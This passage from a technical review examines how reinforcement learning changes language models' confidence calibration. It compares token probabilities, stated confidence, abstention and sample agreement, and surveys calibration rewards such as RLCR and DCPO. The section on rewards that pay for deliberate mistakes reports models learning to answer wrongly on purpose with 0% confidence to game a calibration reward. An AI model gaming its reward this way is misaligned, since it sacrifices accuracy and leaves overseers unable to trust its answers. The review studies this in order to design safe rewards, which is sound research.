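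| | Probability of "yes" | 0.473 / 0.326 | 0.557 / 0.233 | 0.291 / 0.194 |
| | Agreement | 0.345 / 0.242 | 0.684 / 0.135 | 0.767 / 0.082 |

Answer probability separated right from wrong answers less well for the Thinking model than for the Instruct model on all four sets. On MathVista, the Thinking model's PRR was 0.011, so answer probability was almost useless for finding its errors, but its ECE was slightly better than the Instruct model's. The Thinking model got about 80% of those questions right and gave nearly all its answers a probability close to 1, which results in an ECE of about 0.2 regardless of which answers are wrong.

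With a reasoning trace, agreement improved on three of the four sets, but its PRR fell by half on the pet photographs. The paper's claim that agreement stays reliable under reasoning is therefore too strong for simple classification. In Althoubi's text-only tests, agreement also separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well with reasoning on. The evidence better supports the claim that a trace harms agreement less than it harms answer probability.

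The advantage of agreement comes from comparing the ten answers, not merely from taking ten samples. The researchers also averaged the log-probabilities of the same ten answers without checking whether the answers matched. On MathVista, the PRR of this average fell from 0.440 for the Instruct model to 0.036 for the Thinking model, while the PRR of agreement rose from 0.345 to 0.767. Averaging doesn't help if every sample is nearly certain of its own answer, because the average is then high even when the answers differ.

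The Thinking model was trained differently from the Instruct model and also writes a reasoning trace. Prompting the Instruct model to reason had a similar effect on answer probability in most cases, so the trace is probably the main cause, but this comparison doesn't separate out how much the training added.

When a model answers without a trace, its token probability can be a much better guide to whether the answer is right than its stated confidence. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested two small models on food photographs degraded with blur, compression, poor light and other faults. Qwen2-VL-2B stated an average confidence between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition, even in very low light, when it got only 22% right. With strong glare, the AUROC was 0.69 for its stated confidence and 0.91 for its average token probability. This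 evidence is weak because each condition had only 100 photographs. On clean photographs the AUROCs were 0.49 and 0.92, but the model made only one error, so the gap depends on the confidence of one answer. In very low light, token probability wasn't reliably better than chance either.

### Implicit answer conditioning

The Stockholm researchers say answer probability becomes less reliable because of what they call implicit answer conditioning. Once the model has settled on an answer in its trace, that answer is easy to predict whether or not it is right, as in the Saturn and Jupiter example.

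In one example, a model had to read a length from a picture. It answered 3 inches both with and without a trace, but the right answer was 2. Its confidence in the wrong answer rose sharply while it was reasoning and ended higher than without a trace. On MathVista, the researchers measured the probability of the eventual answer at successive points in each trace. It grew at almost the same rate for right and wrong answers, so the increase does little to tell them apart.

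Longer traces went with lower confidence on all the measures, among both right and wrong answers, probably because models write more on harder questions. Zeng and colleagues also found that stated confidence and accuracy fell as traces grew longer, most clearly in DeepSeek-R1. Answer probability was higher when the trace mentioned the eventual answer more often. This held even among wrong answers alone, while agreement among samples and the probability of "yes" showed almost no such relation.

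Those correlations can't establish a cause, because a model may mention an answer more often when the question is easy. To test for one, the researchers took 3,900 OK-VQA questions on which Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct had mentioned its final answer while reasoning, replaced every exact mention in the traces with a placeholder, and recalculated the probability of the same answer. As a control, they replaced an equal number of randomly chosen words or word pieces. They repeated the test on MathVista. The table gives the PRR of answer probability.

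| Text before the answer | OK-VQA | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| No trace | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| Original trace | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Trace with the answer hidden | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Trace with random tokens hidden | 0.210 | −0.032 |

On OK-VQA, hiding the answer in the trace recovered almost all of the lost ranking ability, while hiding random tokens recovered little. The final answers were the same in every version of the trace, so accuracy can't explain the difference. This is strong evidence that explicit mentions of the answer cause most of the loss on these questions.

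The result is weaker on MathVista, where hiding the answer recovered about a fifth of the loss. A mathematical trace can determine the result without stating it, since a line that ends in "7 × 6 =" makes 42 almost certain. Hiding random tokens made the ranking worse than chance, which suggests that gaps in a calculation themselves worsen the ranking and makes the comparison harder to interpret.

In a small further experiment, the researchers asked the same model 200 MathVista questions and then, in the same conversation, told it to reason and answer again several times. After the first round, the probability of the answer was almost exactly 1. They attribute this to the model repeating itself, because its accuracy did not improve from round to round.

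This agrees with the trace-swapping experiment by Yaldiz and colleagues, in which a text-only model adopted the conclusion of a trace from another question and was again nearly certain. Any trace that reaches a conclusion is enough to produce the effect. A model that learns to write long traces through reinforcement learning can therefore appear more overconfident when measured by answer probability, even if the training doesn't otherwise change its confidence.

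The probability of "yes" should be less affected, because the model gives it in a separate step, with its finished answer as input. It avoided the systematic rise but was the most erratic of the three measures. In the condition with reasoning, the model wrote a second trace about its confidence before replying "yes" or "no", and that trace could have influenced the reply in the same way, though the paper doesn't test this.

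### Abstention compared with correctness

Two studies from Google DeepMind compare stated confidence, token probability and abstention in finished models. Neither includes the same models before reinforcement learning, so they show how the measures relate to one another but not how training affected them.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, four models answered 1,000 SimpleQA questions with four options each, then answered the same questions with a fifth option to abstain. GPT-4o got 63.7% right when it had to answer. With the option to abstain, it abstained on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and answered 13.4% incorrectly. If it would otherwise have repeated its earlier answers, about 60% of the answers it withheld would have been right.

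GPT-4o's token probability, corrected by temperature scaling on separate questions, predicted these abstentions much better than question difficulty did. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its corrected confidence was about 77%. That threshold is high for four-option questions, but it fits the prompt, which warned that it was better to be safe than sorry and that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one.

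The researchers also tested whether confidence causally affects abstention. They changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B by adding a direction that separates high-confidence from low-confidence cases. The abstention rate fell from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions the model answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, so the intervention mostly changed how often it answered.

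*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* asks which of two things each measure predicts better, whether the answer is right or whether the model will later withdraw it. A model first answered a question and stated its confidence, with no mention of abstaining. Later it saw its own answer and chose between giving it to a user and replying "I don't know". One can calculate an AUROC for each outcome, and the difference is

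$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

For four models that answered without a reasoning trace, on two question sets, the median $\Delta$ was +0.13 for confidence stated as a phrase, +0.20 for confidence stated as a number, and +0.02 for corrected token probability. Token probability also separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence in either form. In four reasoning models, $\Delta$ for stated confidence was positive in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test set, with a median of +0.16.

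A positive $\Delta$ doesn't by itself mean that stated confidence reflects something other than correctness. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in half its answers and 60% in the other half, is perfectly calibrated, and withdraws every answer below 75%. Its stated confidence predicts withdrawal perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.70, because some of the 90% answers are wrong and many of the 60% answers are right. $\Delta$ is then +0.30, which is larger than the highest value for the phrases in the four models that answered without a trace (+0.26).

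To address this objection, the study removes from stated confidence everything that a linear fit on token probability can explain. The remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but did not predict correctness (0.49). The paper argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness that the model compares with a threshold, the remainder would be noise and would predict neither. But noise in the estimate can itself cause abstention, which would produce the pattern the study found. Suppose the evidence for an answer supports 70% confidence, but the model mistakenly estimates 50%. With a threshold of 60%, it will state 50% and withdraw the answer, so the mistake predicts the withdrawal but is unrelated to correctness.

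The results show that stated confidence and abstention share a component that is missing from token probability and has little to do with correctness. Whether this component is readiness to commit or a shared error, a user who reads "90%" learns more about whether the model will stand by its answer than about whether the answer is right. There is also some evidence that stated confidence and abstention have a common source inside the network. In Gemma 4 31B, a linear probe on the activations just after the answer, before the model had read anything about abstaining, predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would later abstain. A similar probe for correctness reached 0.66.

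Token probability lost its advantage over stated confidence in the reasoning models. Stated confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones in four of the seven cases where token probability was available. This would be expected if almost every answer becomes probable once the model has written its reasoning trace.

The results of Zeng and colleagues also fit the link between stated confidence and abstention, though only loosely. Distillation raised stated confidence on the shared factual questions and nearly eliminated abstention. After reinforcement learning, the 32B model's stated confidence fell slightly, but abstention did not return. The paper on reported confidence suggests that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning may reward expressions of caution without tying them to correctness, but it doesn't test this.

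### Which measure moved which way

None of these five studies reports three or more of the four kinds of measure before and after a single run of reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues come closest, reporting stated confidence and abstention for R1-Distill-Qwen and for DeepCoder and OR1-Preview, which were trained from it with reinforcement learning. The weights of these models are public, so researchers could add token probabilities and agreement among repeated samples for the same questions.

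The table includes only comparisons between versions of a model or between ways of running it. A dash means the study didn't use the measure.

| Comparison | Token probability | Stated confidence | Abstention | Sample agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned against distilled (Zeng and colleagues) | – | ECE lower on reasoning tests (8 of 8), higher on factual tests (4 of 4) | Down by 91% at 14B and 97% at 32B | – |
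| Distilled against distilled plus RL (Zeng and colleagues) | – | ECE lower on reasoning tests when asked in one turn (16 of 16), mixed in a second turn (3 of 8 lower); lower on factual tests (12 of 12) | Almost unchanged, from a very low level | – |
| Answer only against a prompted trace, same weights (*The Cost of Reasoning*) | ECE of the answer's probability higher in 13 of 16 | – | – | ECE lower in 16 of 16 |
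| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct against Thinking (*The Cost of Reasoning*) | Ranking worse on 4 of 4 tests; ECE higher on two and lower on two | – | – | ECE lower on 4 of 4 tests; ranking better on 3 of 4 |

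## Reinforcement learning that rewards calibration

A correctness reward changes a model's confidence only as a side effect. Some researchers instead reward calibration itself, usually by scoring the percentage that the model writes after its answer. Their results show how much a reward can change stated confidence. Once stated confidence is well calibrated, the researchers can also check whether token probabilities, abstention and sample agreement have improved.

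### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule scores a stated probability based on the outcome. The rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability.

The Brier score is proper. Because training maximizes a reward, developers use its negative. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right and the model states $q$, the expected reward is

$$-p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)\,q^2 = -(q-p)^2 - p(1-p)$$

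The last term doesn't depend on $q$, and the term before it reaches its maximum of 0 when $q = p$. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an average reward of −0.24 and stating 99% gives −0.39.

The logarithmic rule gives $\ln q$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. It is also proper, but its penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as the confidence $q$ approaches 100%.

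### Rewards that pay for deliberate mistakes

A model that chooses both its answer and its confidence can exploit a calibration reward. Under the Brier score, a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0% gets the maximum reward of 0, while an honest attempt with a 60% chance of being right gets −0.24 on average. The table gives the expected reward for four schemes when the model states its true chance of being right.

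| Chance of being right | Brier alone | Logarithm alone | Correctness plus Brier | Correctness plus logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | −0.61 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | −0.67 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | −0.33 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

When the reward is correctness plus the Brier score, the expected reward is $p^2$, where $p$ is the chance that the answer is right. This rises with $p$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. When the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, a deliberately wrong answer earns more on average than an honest answer with less than about a 0.65 chance of being right.

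Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, derived the general conditions under which a reward avoids this problem. The Brier term is safe only if its weight is no larger than that of correctness. The logarithmic term is unsafe at any weight, although a small weight confines the problem to answers that are very unlikely to be right. In their experiments, models trained with unsafe rewards learned to make deliberate mistakes on some questions, while the safe rewards resisted this.

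They also connect these rewards to abstention, where a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer sets the threshold for answering at $t$. Suppose one scores a model at every threshold $t$ from 0 to 1, counts it as answering wherever $t$ is below its stated confidence $c$, and adds up the scores with a weight of $2(1-t)$. A right answer and a wrong answer then earn

$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-c)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\int_0^c 2t\,dt = -c^2$$

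This is the correctness-plus-Brier reward. A model that maximizes it states its confidence as a percentage, which a user can compare with any threshold to decide whether the model should answer or abstain.

Proper rules can differ in how heavily they penalize overconfidence and underconfidence. The Brier rule treats them equally. If the true chance is 60%, stating either 80% or 40% raises the expected penalty by 0.04 compared with stating 60%. Tan, Lin and colleagues designed other proper rules that penalize overconfidence less or underconfidence less, and models trained on them tended to err in the direction that was penalized less. Rewarding only correctness is the limiting case in which overconfidence has no penalty. These experiments tested only stated confidence.

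### Correctness plus a Brier reward

Damani and colleagues call their method Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence, and receives the correctness-plus-Brier reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several supplied paragraphs. A third of the questions kept both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, a third had one removed, and a third had both removed. The table compares the starting model, plain RLVR and RLCR on HotPotQA and six other question sets.

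| Model and measure | HotPotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other sets, accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, stated | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| RLVR, stated | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLVR, answer probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The RLVR model's stated confidence has the same AUROC and ECE as if the model had written "100%" after every answer. The model was never asked for a confidence during training, so the correctness reward inflated its stated confidence indirectly. RLCR reduced ECE on HotPotQA to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy. However, HotPotQA is a favorable test because a model can often see from the supplied text that a paragraph is missing. On the other datasets, ECE was still 0.21. When Damani and colleagues trained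 on mathematics instead, ECE on mathematics was 0.10 after RLCR and 0.26 after RLVR, again with nearly equal accuracy.

Most of the improvement comes from the reward, though some comes from the written analysis of uncertainty. Asking the RLVR model for the same analysis lowered its ECE on HotPotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the analysis from the RLCR model raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09.

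On HotPotQA, the RLVR model's answer probability was far too high, but it separated correct from incorrect answers slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did. After plain RLVR, the answer tokens therefore still carried some information about correctness that the stated percentage lacked. This doesn't hold generally, since answer probability had an AUROC of 0.52 on mathematics, which is close to chance. Damani and colleagues report answer probability only for the RLVR model, so we can't tell from their results whether RLCR changed it.

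They also tested whether a model states high confidence in contradictory answers, by sampling several responses per question and averaging the stated confidence for each distinct answer. Since only one answer can be right, these averages should add up to at most 1. A model that gives "Saturn" 0.8 in some samples and "Jupiter" 0.7 in others totals 1.5. After RLCR, the totals were close to 1 on HotPotQA but above 1 on the other sets shown, though lower than after RLVR. So even with a calibration reward, stated confidence depends partly on which answer the trace happened to reach.

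### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

Training the answer and the confidence separately is one way to prevent deliberate mistakes. *Rewarding Doubt* (Stangel, Bani-Harouni and colleagues, 2025) uses a logarithmic reward on stated confidence, clipped so that the penalty stays finite. Damani and colleagues object that a reward for calibration alone can harm accuracy. This objection is weaker if a developer first trains the model with RLVR and then trains only its confidence.

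Ma and colleagues train both at once but give them different rewards. In their method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), the tokens of the reasoning and the answer receive the ordinary correctness reward. The confidence tokens receive

$$R_c = -\left|\,c - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,a + \tfrac{1}{2}\,z\right)\right|$$

where $c$ is the stated confidence, $a$ is the share of right responses in the group and $z$ is 1 if this response is right and 0 otherwise. GRPO then calculates a separate advantage for each part.

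Ma and colleagues justify the separation with a proof that, in an overconfident model, the update that raises accuracy works against the update that reduces calibration error. The proof treats the accuracy that confidence should match as fixed, even though the first update raises it. Suppose half of a model's responses are right, and it states 90% confidence for the right ones and 80% for the wrong ones. Its average confidence is 85%, which is 35 points too high. If training makes 60% of the responses right, average confidence rises to 86%, which is only 26 points too high. When average confidence rises only because more responses are right, it can never rise by more than accuracy does, so the conflict disappears once the rise in accuracy is taken into account.

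Separation may help for a different reason. With a single reward, a wrong answer followed by an appropriately low "10%" scores worse than a right answer followed by "90%", so GRPO lowers the probability of both the wrong answer and the "10%". This effect averages out over many samples but makes learning noisier. DCPO scores the confidence separately, so the "10%" gets a good score. The table shows Ma and colleagues' results for stated confidence, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

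| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| After GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| After RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| After DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

The GRPO model scored 60.4% when the prompt didn't ask for a confidence, so DCPO is about as accurate as GRPO. Ma and colleagues conclude that RLCR gives up accuracy for calibration. They cite AIME24, where the GRPO model that also had to state a confidence got 40.0% right and the RLCR model got 32.8%. But the gap between these two models averages only 0.9 points over all five benchmarks. When Ma and colleagues gave DCPO's two parts a joint reward, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258, which is good evidence that separating the rewards helps in their set-up.

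Tan, Lin and colleagues point out that DCPO's reward isn't a proper scoring rule. If 60% of the responses in a group are right, the target is 0.8 for right responses and 0.3 for wrong ones. A model that can't tell which of its responses are right earns the most by always stating 80%. If the reward used squared error instead of absolute error, the model would earn the most by stating 60%. The measured ECE is low anyway, perhaps because about 120 training steps are too few to reach the reward's optimum. Ma and colleagues scored the DCPO model only on stated confidence, although they also measured token probability for the starting model and for GRPO.

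### A narrow range of starting values

Rewards on stated confidence are also limited by the narrow range of percentages that models write before calibration training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that three models sampled before such training stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses. The paper also proves that the push towards any percentage is proportional to how often the model writes it. For example, if 60% of a set of answers are right, and the model writes "95%" almost always and "60%" once in 200 responses, the push towards "60%" is about 0.0006. If it writes each half the time, the push is 0.03, or 50 times as strong.

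Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses per question and replace each stated confidence with the average of the question's success rate and the response's correctness. The model learns the new confidence values from all responses but learns the reasoning only from correct ones. They train on equal numbers of examples for each confidence value because 61% of the raw targets were exactly 0 or 1. Cacioli's fine-tuned model, which had no such balancing, stated 5% or 95% almost every time.

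They applied CalibSFT to Qwen3-8B before each of five existing methods and tested stated confidence on eight mathematical and eight general question sets. The table shows three of the methods.

| Training | Mathematics: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | General: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.719 | 0.344 | 45.4% | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| RLVR | 64.2% | 0.732 | 0.315 | 43.9% | 0.642 | 0.515 |
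| CalibSFT alone | 58.5% | 0.799 | 0.142 | 46.4% | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.824 | 0.145 | 44.0% | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.863 | 0.086 | 45.7% | 0.713 | 0.182 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 65.6% | 0.811 | 0.169 | 43.7% | 0.699 | 0.240 |
| CalibSFT, then Rewarding Doubt | 67.6% | 0.870 | 0.143 | 45.5% | 0.739 | 0.189 |
| DCPO | 64.7% | 0.782 | 0.122 | 44.0% | 0.681 | 0.324 |
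| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 64.8% | 0.851 | 0.104 | 44.8% | 0.727 | 0.173 |

All the calibration rewards improved on plain RLVR without reducing accuracy. RLCR was slightly more accurate than DCPO here, which doesn't reproduce the loss of accuracy that Ma and colleagues attribute to RLCR. All three methods trained only on mathematics and had much higher ECE on the general sets, which CalibSFT reduced by up to about half. CalibSFT alone improved ECE on the general sets but lowered AUROC, so the model learned to state lower confidence but not which answers warranted it.

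### A loss on the answer token

Yaldiz and colleagues had found almost no moderate answer-token probabilities for a reward to reinforce, so they use a loss that acts directly on the probability and doesn't depend on sampling. GRPO trains the reasoning as usual, and log loss trains the decision token. The target is a probability of 1 on the chosen label if the answer is right, and an even spread over all the options if it is wrong. They chose an even spread because a lower target for the chosen label could make the model answer against its own reasoning.

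In all twelve combinations of model size and test set, this lowered ECE compared with GRPO, from 13.3% to 8.5% on average. Average accuracy was practically unchanged at 86%. SFT still had lower ECE in nine of the twelve combinations, but was less accurate.

The target itself leaves some overconfidence. If the model is right with chance $p$ and there are $K$ options, the loss is lowest at

$$p + \frac{1-p}{K}$$

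For two options and a chance of 0.6, that is 0.8. The excess shrinks as accuracy or the number of options grows, so it is small in most of these tests. Yaldiz and colleagues measured only the decision token's probability, so their results don't show whether a percentage written by the same model would also become lower after wrong answers, or whether its samples would disagree more.

### Overconfidence from the algorithm

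Even a proper scoring rule can produce an overconfident model if the training algorithm distorts it. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to forecast yes-or-no events and rewarded them with the logarithm of the probability they gave the actual outcome. They compared GRPO with PPO, with REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group, and with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation.

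Their first experiment used simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate of "yes", and a minimal model that only chose a probability from 0.01 to 0.99. In the second, Qwen3-4B forecast whether reducing a particular gene's activity would strongly affect a given trait of a cell, with real laboratory results as outcomes.

| Algorithm | Simulation: AUROC | ECE | Gene experiments: AUROC | ECE |
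|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.75 | 0.239 | 0.69 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.82 | 0.002 | 0.72 | 0.036 |
| RLOO | 0.82 | 0.002 | 0.72 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.82 | 0.005 | 0.72 | 0.038 |

In the simulation, GRPO drove the forecast to 0.99 for every category with a true rate above 0.5 and to 0.01 for every category below it. The first two rows differ only in the division, so the division must cause these extreme forecasts.

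For example, suppose the true chance of "yes" is 70%, and a group has two responses, one forecasting 70% and the other 90%. Without the division, the 90% forecast has an advantage of +0.13 if the outcome is "yes" and −0.55 if it is "no". The average is −0.08, so training correctly makes that forecast less likely. With the division, its advantage is +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", because the division removes the size of the difference. The average becomes $0.7 - 0.3 = +0.4$, so training makes the overconfident forecast more likely. The same would happen with 99% against 90%, so the forecast keeps rising. In larger groups the division removes only part of the size, but Bereket and Leskovec show that the bias has the same direction and grows as the forecasts become more extreme. They found a similar bias when they calculated advantages for a Brier reward, though they didn't train a model with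 one.

These forecasts are stated probabilities of outside events, and Bereket and Leskovec didn't measure token probabilities, agreement among samples or the model's confidence in its own answers. The difference matters because every forecast in a group is scored against the same outcome, while a group of answers to a mathematics problem usually contains both right and wrong ones. If the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, the distortion should still affect an RLCR-style reward on questions where a model's responses are all right or all wrong.

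### Do the other measures follow?

In theory, a reward for calibrated stated confidence shouldn't calibrate token probabilities or agreement among samples. Take again the questions that a model can't tell apart, where "A" is right 60% of the time and "B" 40%. With the RLCR reward and correctly stated percentages, "A" earns $0.6^2 = 0.36$ on average and "B" earns $0.4^2 = 0.16$. If the model answers "A" with probability $q$, it earns $0.16 + 0.2\,q$. The slope is 0.2, as under a plain correctness reward, so the incentive to always answer "A" is equally strong. The ideal RLCR model states 60%, which is perfectly calibrated, but it answers "A" in every sample with a token probability near 1, so its token probability and sample agreement are both 0.4 too high.

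The CalibSFT paper is the only one in this group that tests a trained model on all three measures. It reports that calibration improved for token probabilities and agreement among samples as well as for stated confidence. It attributes the improvement to the supervised stage, which changes more than stated confidence because it also trains the model on correct solutions. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the calculation above, which concerns the reward.

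Damani and colleagues provide indirect evidence that stated confidence, once trained, contains information missing from agreement among samples. They sampled several answers per question from the RLCR model and weighted each answer's vote by its stated confidence. On average across seven question sets, the weighted vote was more accurate than a plain majority vote or a vote weighted by the likelihood of the text. Weighting would have added nothing if RLCR had only trained stated confidence to repeat the vote count. Althoubi found no significant gain from weighting votes by token probabilities or similar signals in models without such training.

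## How the metric and the baseline change the verdict

Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning leaves models extremely overconfident, while Zeng and colleagues conclude that it improves calibration. The first group measured the probability of an answer token and the second a stated percentage, so they could both be right. But several rows of their tables show nearly the same pattern, in which accuracy rises and ECE falls by about the same amount, and the two groups describe it in opposite terms. A made-up model with known accuracy shows how that can happen.

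### Three measures on the same answers

Suppose a model gets 90% of 50 easy questions right and 30% of 50 hard ones, so its accuracy is 60%. Three measures of its confidence give these values for the same 100 answers:

| Measure | Confidence, easy | Confidence, hard | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
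| C | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

A has the best ECE and B the best AUROC. A user who can check only half of the answers would find 35 of the 40 errors with B by checking the 50 answers with the lower confidence. With A, the user would have to pick at random and would find about 20. Recalibrating B is also easy. Mapping 0.95 to 0.90 and 0.75 to 0.30 lowers ECE to 0 and the Brier score to 0.15. No such mapping helps A, because it gives every answer the same confidence.

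A and B have almost equal Brier scores, for different reasons. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) note in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that the score is the sum of the squared calibration error and a term that depends on how well the confidence values separate right answers from wrong ones. The two terms are 0 and 0.24 for A, 0.10 and 0.15 for B, and 0.14 and 0.24 for C.

Now suppose that training raises the model's accuracy from 60% to 75% while measure C stays at 0.98 for every answer. Its ECE falls from 0.38 to 0.23 and its Brier score from 0.38 to 0.24. Both metrics improve substantially, although the model's confidence is unchanged and still doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. It would be fair to say either that the model is better calibrated or that it is just as confident in its wrong answers as before.

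### Average confidence is at most accuracy plus ECE

Papers often publish accuracy and ECE without average confidence, but these two numbers set a limit on it. Average confidence minus accuracy is the weighted sum of the gaps in the bins, and a sum of gaps can't exceed the sum of their absolute values:

$$\overline{\mathrm{conf}} - \overline{\mathrm{acc}} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr) \;\le\; \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr| = \mathrm{ECE}$$

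Average confidence is at most accuracy plus ECE, and the two are equal when no bin is underconfident. Measure B has no underconfident bin, so its accuracy of 0.60 plus its ECE of 0.25 equals its average confidence of 0.85, the average of 0.95 and 0.75.

Accuracy plus ECE is an upper limit on average confidence, and if some bins are underconfident, it is too high by twice their contribution to ECE. The difference can be large. On TriviaQA, Xie and colleagues' model after GRPO had an accuracy of 0.54 and an ECE of 0.19, which gives a limit of 0.73, but its average confidence was 0.50. If a paper also reports PCE computed with the same bins, average confidence can be calculated exactly as accuracy minus ECE plus twice the PCE. Ma and colleagues report both, but some of their PCE values are larger than the ECE values beside them, so the formula can't be trusted for their results.

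Accuracy and ECE must also cover the same answers. This excludes the factual sets in Zeng and colleagues' main table, where ECE covers only the questions a model attempted but accuracy seems to cover all of them.

### The published tables again

The table below applies the limit to five comparisons of a model before and after reinforcement learning with a correctness reward. All figures are percentages.

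| Model and test | Measure | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, CommonsenseQA (Yaldiz and colleagues) | Answer token | 67.5 → 73.7 | 29.9 → 24.4 | 97.4 → 98.1 |
| Distilled 14B model, AIME (Zeng and colleagues) | Stated | 46.7 → 57.7 | 34.2 → 22.2 | 80.9 → 79.9 |
| Distilled 32B model, AIME (Zeng and colleagues) | Stated | 65.7 → 51.3 | 24.0 → 18.3 | 89.7 → 69.6 |
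| Qwen3-8B, eight mathematical sets (*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors*) | Stated | 59.3 → 64.2 | 34.4 → 31.5 | 93.7 → 95.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, eight general sets (same study) | Stated | 45.4 → 43.9 | 46.9 → 51.5 | 92.3 → 95.4 |

For Qwen3-1.7B the limit should be very close to the true average, because the confidence histograms show nearly all answers near 1. The model's confidence therefore stayed at 97% or 98%, and ECE fell because it got more questions right. The same holds across the study's twelve combinations of model size and test set. GRPO raised accuracy by 5.9 points on average and lowered ECE by 5.0, and accuracy plus ECE rose in eleven of the twelve. This is why Yaldiz and colleagues describe calibration as largely unimproved.

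The 14B row shows the same pattern. Accuracy rose by 11 points, ECE fell by 12, and the limit on average confidence moved by one point. On the other three reasoning tests the limit moved even less, from 78.4% to 78.6% on GPQA, from 79.3% to 79.2% on SuperGPQA and from 85.2% to 84.9% on LiveBench. Zeng and colleagues take the lower ECE as evidence that reinforcement learning improves the alignment between confidence and correctness. The gap did become smaller, but there is little evidence in these figures that the model changed the confidence it states. Most of the earlier drop in ECE from distillation also came from higher accuracy. Between the instruction-tuned and distilled versions of the 32B model, ECE on AIME fell by 51 points while accuracy rose by 56.

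AUROC is stronger evidence for Zeng and colleagues, because a model that gives every answer the same confidence has an AUROC of 0.5 at any accuracy. On AIME, the 14B model's AUROC rose from 0.847 to 0.873 after reinforcement learning, so its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better. Yaldiz and colleagues don't report AUROC, so we can't tell from their tables whether the answer-token probabilities, all close to 1, became more or less informative.

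The 32B model on AIME is the exception. After Skywork trained it further, its accuracy dropped by 14 points and its ECE still fell, so higher accuracy can't explain the lower ECE. AUROC rose from 0.813 to 0.928, which means the new model's confidence better separates correct answers from incorrect ones. The limit on average confidence fell from 89.7% to 69.6%. If the distilled model was overconfident in most bins, as is likely given its ECE, the new model states much lower confidence. This would be good evidence that reinforcement learning can lower stated confidence, but the result is hard to generalize. A 14-point loss on competition mathematics is odd for a model just trained on mathematics and code. On GPQA and SuperGPQA the limit fell by only about 3 points, and on LiveBench it rose from 88.5% to 92.1% while ECE halved.

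The two Qwen3-8B rows come from one training run with a plain correctness reward, reported in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. By ECE, the run improved calibration on mathematics and worsened it on general questions. But the limit on average confidence rose on both, by 2.0 and 3.1 points. Most likely, the model became a little more confident everywhere, while its accuracy rose more than its confidence on the kind of question it trained on and fell on the others.

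### Bins

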